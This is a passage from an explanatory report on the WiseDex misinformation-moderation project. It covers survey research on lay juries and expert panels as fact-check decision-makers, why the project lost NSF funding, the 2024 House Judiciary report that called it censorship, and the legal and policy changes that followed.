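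*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), the main publication from this work, reports a larger survey that the team ran in July and August 2023. The team asked 3,000 Americans to rate 20 decision-makers each. Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who might or might not have passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Expert panels always had three members. Respondents had to imagine that each panel had made a decision they disagreed with, because a decision-maker's legitimacy matters most to people who dislike the result. They then answered five questions, including whether the panel was trustworthy and whether it should have the authority to decide. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, some calculated from the study's regression estimates.

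| Decision-maker | Perceived legitimacy |
| --- | --- |
| Three domain experts, with discussion | 4.33 |
| Thirty qualified laypeople, nationally representative, with discussion | 4.21 |
| Three domain experts, no discussion | 4.17 |
| Thirty qualified laypeople, politically balanced, with discussion | 4.15 |
| Three professional fact-checkers, no discussion | 4.14 |
| Three journalists, no discussion | 3.72 |
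| Three unqualified laypeople, politically balanced, no discussion | 3.61 |
| Three unqualified laypeople, nationally representative, no discussion | 3.45 |
| Three unqualified users of the platform, no discussion | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

A well-designed lay jury can thus do about as well as experts, and far better than the head of the company, who scored the same as a coin flip. Martel and colleagues compared the best lay juries with experts who didn't confer, and experts who did confer scored slightly higher. But when respondents had to choose between two panels, they chose the best lay juries as often as the best experts (about 67% of the time).

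Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, Democrats did the opposite, and independents saw little difference. Republicans and Democrats gave lay juries similar ratings, so the disagreement was mostly about experts. Even so, Republicans preferred domain experts to a small, unqualified lay jury.

Even the best panels scored only around 4, the "neutral" midpoint of the scale, after respondents imagined a decision they disliked. That may be as much as any moderator can hope for. Respondents also rated hypothetical panels and saw no real decisions.

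The results also raise doubts about WiseDex's reliance on a casebook, rather than a test, to make jurors well informed. The survey told respondents that every jury would get background information and could search for more, but they still gave lower ratings to juries that hadn't passed a test. They might have been more impressed by a casebook if they had been told that an expert wrote it, but nobody has tested this combination of expert evidence and lay verdict.

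The other doubt is about how much time juries would take. People saw a jury of 30 as more legitimate than a jury of 3, but increasing it to 3,000 added nothing. Thirty jurors spending one hour each on 1,400 claims would need 42,000 hours, almost forty times as many as the experts. A jury of three would need only 4,200 hours, but it would lose much of the legitimacy that was the reason for having a jury.

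An earlier experiment, co-written by Zhang of the WiseDex team, was less encouraging. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed Facebook users four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The study used posts that people disagreed about and randomly attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Across 93 valid responses, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries for perceived legitimacy, on a 20-point range. Juries did no better than algorithms, although the researchers had expected them to score highest. Some participants worried that jurors would impose their own views or that nobody would vet them properly.

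This fits the low score that Martel and colleagues found for unqualified platform users, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues also measured the effect of the decision itself. Whether people agreed with the outcome could change their rating by up to 7.4 points, more than four times the gap between experts and juries. The sample was small. Picking contested posts probably made outcomes matter more than they would in routine cases, but a better jury can still win over only some of the people who dislike its decisions.

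### From a verdict to an action

People who agree that a post is misleading may still disagree about what a platform should do with it. Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, analysed what the searchers in Resnick's study wanted platforms to do with the same 368 articles. A majority wanted an information label on 104 articles, reduced distribution for 70 and removal for 12. For 146 articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a label, so any decision would have disappointed a large minority. Only one article had more than 70% support for removal.

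Raters can judge an article misleading without agreeing on what a platform should do about it. An article from the satirical site The Babylon Bee, for example, attributed to Bill Clinton the view that allegations of sexual misconduct should disqualify a man from public office. On average, raters scored it 6 out of 7 for being misleading but only 4 for potential harm. Of the raters, 78% wanted a label, 50% wanted reduced distribution and 38% wanted removal.

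Politics accounted for only part of the disagreement. Liberals and conservatives wanted action on similar numbers of articles, though each group was harder on sources from the other side. People within each group also disagreed with one another.

Ratings of misleadingness and harm together predicted fairly well which actions a majority would support. Under the study's model, an article that scored 4 for misleadingness and 3 for harm would get a label, while one that scored 4 and 5 would also get reduced distribution. This supports WiseDex's decision to ask juries about both. The study may overstate the link, since the same people gave the ratings just before choosing an action and may have wanted to be consistent. In any case, WiseDex left the choice of action to each platform.

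That division of labour also affects whether a jury would be entitled to decide, regardless of whether it is accurate or popular. Pan and colleagues distinguish perceived legitimacy, which a survey can measure, from normative legitimacy, which depends on whether someone's authority is well justified. A jury might satisfy most of the public and still have no right to limit what a minority can say.

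WiseDex had a reasonable case for its juries, which would represent different viewpoints, work from public evidence, be open to appeal and apply criteria that platforms had already chosen. But the people whose posts were judged would have had no say in choosing the jurors, the experts or the organisation running the process. Representation also doesn't protect a group that is always outvoted. Atreja and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority, such as two-thirds, before a platform acts. This would protect minorities from having too many of their posts restricted, but would leave them more exposed to misinformation about them.

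The answer may also depend on who uses the jury. Martel and colleagues asked only about companies moderating their own platforms, and warned that people would probably judge government moderation differently. WiseDex's juries would have served private companies, but a government agency paid for the project's first year, and the survey didn't cover that arrangement.

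## Why the project ended and why it was called censorship

The WiseDex team needed Phase II funding from NSF to build the full system. It applied in May 2022 but did not get the money. Less than two years later, a congressional committee presented the unbuilt system as an example of government-funded censorship.

### The second phase and what the team delivered

The WiseDex proposal planned 1,400 claim profiles for Phase II, covering only English and Spanish. Platforms that wanted help with other languages, such as Tagalog or Hindi, would have had to wait until years three to five, after NSF's two years of funding had ended.

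By then the project would have needed paying customers. TrustLab planned to sell commercial versions of the claim matcher and the reviewer assistant, while researchers and other non-commercial users would get the database for free. During the second year the team would also find a permanent home for the database, probably a new or existing nonprofit or an industry consortium. Platforms would pay for the database directly, or moderation vendors would buy licences and pass on the cost.

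The team had some evidence of demand, as six potential customers said they were interested in trying the reviewer assistant in their operations. They included two very large platforms and a vendor that managed contract reviewers. Vendors had a clear motive, since platforms judge them on speed and inter-rater reliability. But the six had seen only mock-ups, and several cared mainly about being able to try the tool without changing their own software, so their interest was weak evidence that they would buy it. Their interest also concerned the assistant, which helps with posts already in the queue, rather than the search terms that were supposed to find more of them.

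NSF chose six of the twelve teams for Phase II and gave each $5 million. WiseDex was not among them, and its archived site gives no reason. NSF made its choice in 2022 and the House committee's report came out in February 2024, so the House inquiry can't have been the cause. NSF also doesn't seem to have objected to matching posts with claims, since one of the winners was a project by Meedan, WiseDex's partner. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter for the Daily Caller News Foundation, described that project in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024) as developing algorithms to scan "millions of posts" and map them to "misinformation narratives".

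The table compares the plan for Phase II with what the team reported producing.

| Planned | Produced |
| --- | --- |
| 1,400 claim profiles | A sample profile, pilot casebooks by six epidemiologists, and pilot queries for six claims |
| Jury judgments on every claim | Surveys on which juries people would accept |
| Reviewer assistant | Mock-ups |
| Claim matcher using the profiles | None, though TrustLab already had one that used fact-checks |
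| Policy trees for health, elections, climate change and conflict between groups | None |
| Monthly benchmark datasets and report cards on platforms | None |
| Online course on trust and safety work | None |

After the rejection, the team continued its work on juries and keywords, looked for other ways to deploy parts of the system, and invited inquiries from clients, partners and funders. The project closed in 2023. The archived site names no platform that used any part of WiseDex, and there is no public sign that the six interested customers got their trial or that any platform labelled or removed a post because of the project.

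### The House report

On 6 February 2024, the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government released an interim staff report, *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. Republicans controlled both bodies, and Jim Jordan of Ohio chaired them. The full title, as it appears in the committee's *Reports*, accuses NSF of funding automated tools to censor online speech "at scale" and of trying to cover this up.

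The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* summarises the argument that NSF had paid universities and nonprofits to develop AI tools that governments and technology companies could use to restrict some viewpoints and promote others. The staff also accused misinformation researchers of coercing platforms by publishing criticism that would bring bad press if a company was slow to act. The report focused on four projects that had received $13 million in total, of which WiseDex received $750,000, or about 6%.

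The most damaging evidence against WiseDex was its own team's speaker's notes for a presentation to NSF in October 2021. In them, the Michigan researchers offered their service to platform policymakers who wanted somebody outside the company to make difficult judgments, and described it as "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Jordan read the passage aloud at a hearing on the day the report came out. Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, said it was extremely concerning that the researchers regarded censorship as a responsibility.

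Jordan told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that the notes showed Michigan "making their pitch to the government to get taxpayer money". The timing doesn't quite fit, because NSF had announced the Phase I awards in September 2021 and the team already had the only money it would ever get from the programme. The team may have been hoping for Phase II funding, but its design had changed by the time it applied.

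The charge of a cover-up was aimed more at NSF than at the researchers. Richardson testified that after she reported on the grants, NSF devised a media strategy under which teams were told to emphasise the "pro-democracy" nature of their work. NSF staff also considered taking videos about the projects off YouTube. According to The College Fix, notes from two planning sessions included advice to researchers to give examples from both political sides and to "use sports metaphors". The participants also discussed a blacklist of media outlets, but at least one University of Michigan researcher objected because of how it would look.

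An agency that funds research on public trust should not consider which reporters to avoid, and the Michigan objection was apparently about appearances rather than principle. But worrying about bad coverage is different from hiding censorship. The emails show that NSF expected people to call the projects censorship, as people already were.

### The replies

An NSF spokesperson denied the charge in the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024), saying that the agency did not censor anyone and had no role in content policies. The spokesperson said that NSF had followed guidance from Congress and had invested in research on technologies such as those behind deepfakes so that policymakers could make informed decisions.

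The first part of this answer is consistent with what is known about WiseDex, but the second part describes a different kind of project. The WiseDex team was designing a product to help companies find posts and act on them, which the NSF programme had encouraged it to do. It wasn't studying deepfakes or advising policymakers on regulation.

Three Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees NSF, replied the next day. They called the report a "baseless partisan attack" and compared it with earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They said that the researchers, some of them students, had faced intimidation by the committee and death threats from online mobs. If so, the inquiry caused serious harm. They did not discuss WiseDex or explain the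 speaker's notes.

The researchers said little. Resnick referred The College Fix to the project's website. Michael Wagner, who worked on the University of Wisconsin's project, wrote that it "censors exactly no one".

Some free-speech groups had already criticised the committee's wider investigation of misinformation researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Condemns Effort by Congressional Panel to Intimidate Researchers* called it an effort at intimidation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE)'s *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* warned that demands for academics' research records raised "serious red flags". But FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, testified at Jordan's hearing that the group also worried about federal funding for AI tools that target speech.

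### How well the charge fits WiseDex

The committee had no evidence that WiseDex was involved in censorship, if that means the government making platforms suppress speech. Nobody used the system. The committee was still looking for evidence of coercion when it published its report. Jordan subpoenaed NSF the same day, saying that Congress needed to "gauge the extent" to which NSF officials had coerced or worked with technology companies.

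The more reasonable complaint is about what WiseDex was meant to become, but the notes date from October 2021, when the team was still planning golden sets and a forecasting service. The staff report, as The College Fix quotes it, describes WiseDex as a tool that could use AI to assess the truth of content and help platforms decide what to remove. That loosely describes the forecasting service, which the team dropped. In the 2022 design, people judged the claims, and software only looked for posts that made those claims.

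The notes remain relevant despite the change of plan, because platforms would still have left the difficult judgment to an outside jury, which would have decided whether a claim was misleading and how harmful it was. But each platform would have chosen its own penalty, or none, so it is hard to describe WiseDex as a way of imposing one set of speech rules on the whole internet.

Even so, public money would have helped to build a shared list of claims for companies to act against. Sharing the list would have saved platforms work, but it could also have spread mistakes among them. Lee Fang, a journalist who testified at the hearing, said that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had treated reports that COVID might have come from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory. If a WiseDex jury had made the same mistake, every platform that relied on its judgment could have acted on it, in several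 languages. Outsiders could have appealed with new evidence, but the proposal has no procedure for restoring posts that platforms had already removed.

Government agencies might also have influenced the verdicts indirectly, because casebooks had to rely on existing sources, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page used in the pilot. That page was a sensible source for a question about immune response, but a casebook that relies on an agency is not much of an independent check when people disagree about whether the agency's advice is right. A jury could send back a biased casebook, but only if it noticed the bias.

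The source of the claims was another problem. For the 2022 US election, the team had arranged to receive a stream of misleading content from the Election Integrity Partnership, researchers who tracked election rumours. Jordan accused the same group of sending platforms thousands of links to posts it wanted taken down, mostly by conservatives. Even fair juries would not have corrected a partisan slant in the claims they received. If a source sent 80 claims popular with Republicans and 20 popular with Democrats, and juries found half of each group misleading, the list would have 40 Republican claims and 10 Democratic ones. That imbalance might reflect what was circulating or where people had looked, and nobody could tell which from the verdicts. The project did have other sources, including paid searchers and fact-checks, which would have diluted any slant.

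The planned report cards come closest to the coercion that the committee's staff described. They would have given advocacy groups and policymakers figures on how many violating posts each platform had missed. This would have put the same kind of pressure on platforms that newspapers and campaigners often do, and each platform would have been measured against its own policy. A company could even have improved its results by dropping a rule it didn't enforce.

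The team acknowledged in the WiseDex proposal that wrongly flagged posts "threaten free speech", and argued that better matching would reduce their number. It also planned a survey asking Americans whether they would want various imaginary enforcement systems switched on, given how many correct and mistaken decisions each one made. The answers would have shown how many mistakes people would accept to catch more misinformation, and whether this depended on the topic. The survey would have been useful even without the rest of the system.

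"Censorship tool" is a poor description of a system that left the rules and penalties to private companies. But the team itself used the word "censorship", and critics had good reason to ask who would choose the claims, the experts and the evidence. Those questions would have been just as important if a foundation had paid for the project, but government funding made them more urgent because it also raised a constitutional question.

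### The legal question

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. At the hearing, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, argued that it should cover grants too, because if Congress can't pass a law that abridges speech, NSF can't award a grant that does. Fang agreed that the government may not censor by proxy. But when Issa pressed him on the NSF grants, he said only that the potential was there and that the answer depended on evidence that someone had used the programmes to censor Americans.

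Two Supreme Court rulings that summer left Issa's question open. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided in June 2024, two states and five social media users sought an injunction to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them future harm that an injunction would prevent. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

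*Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few days later, was about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and arrangement of posts for a feed according to its own standards.

Under *Moody*, a platform that used WiseDex to apply its own rules to its feed would probably have been exercising its right to free expression. Under *Murthy*, a user who wanted a court to block the grant would have had to trace the loss of a post to NSF, which would have been difficult when a jury had judged the claim and the platform had chosen the penalty. Neither case involved research grants, though. A project in which officials helped to pick the claims would have been much easier to challenge, but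 the WiseDex proposal did not give them that role.

### What has changed since 2025

Stopping the funding was a more direct remedy for Republicans than a lawsuit. At the 2024 hearing, Thomas Massie of Kentucky entered into the record a bill that would ban federal grants for disinformation research. The executive branch acted first. President Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in April NSF began cancelling grants for research on misinformation. NSF said it would no longer support efforts to combat misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech.

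WiseDex no longer had a grant to cancel when Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal organisation, requested records from Michigan and four other universities in late January 2025 (*ADF presses five major universities for records on government censorship*, 2025). The organisation cited the "externalizing" phrase from the speaker's notes, which the team had written more than three years earlier.

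After faculty groups sued, a judge ordered that hundreds of NSF and National Institutes of Health grants be restored, according to Eos (2026), which cautioned that such victories might not survive an appeal. These orders covered research in general, and restoring an old grant doesn't oblige NSF to make a new one. Anyone who wanted to build WiseDex now would probably have to find its $5 million elsewhere. NSF's money was needed only for the first two years, so a foundation or a group of companies could in principle replace it.

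Meta's policy change did more damage to the design. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on notes written and rated by users, as X does. It kept professional fact-checkers in other countries for the time being.

This threatened the supply of fact-checks, since Meta had been paying American organisations to produce them. WiseDex could have found claims without fact-checks, through tiplines and paid searchers. Writing the casebooks would have been harder, because the team expected a published fact-check to provide much or all of the information that a casebook needed. Without one, an expert who could not do original research would have had to rely more on journals and government agencies, and would probably have needed longer than the pilot's 49 minutes.

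It also removed much of Meta's reason to be a customer. WiseDex was for companies that employed reviewers to find misleading posts and act on them. Under Meta's new system, users decide which posts get a note, and a note doesn't reduce a post's distribution as a fact-check did. People who write notes might find a public casebook useful, but they wouldn't pay for it. Twitter had already gone in the same direction by dropping its COVID policy, the WiseDex team's main example of a policy tree.

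Europe may be the best remaining market. The WiseDex team expected new European Union rules to give large platforms more responsibility and to increase the penalties for noncompliance. But an American company that bought such a service would still face trouble at home. In reports published in July 2025 and February 2026, the House Judiciary Committee attacked European regulation as a "foreign censorship threat" to speech in the United States.
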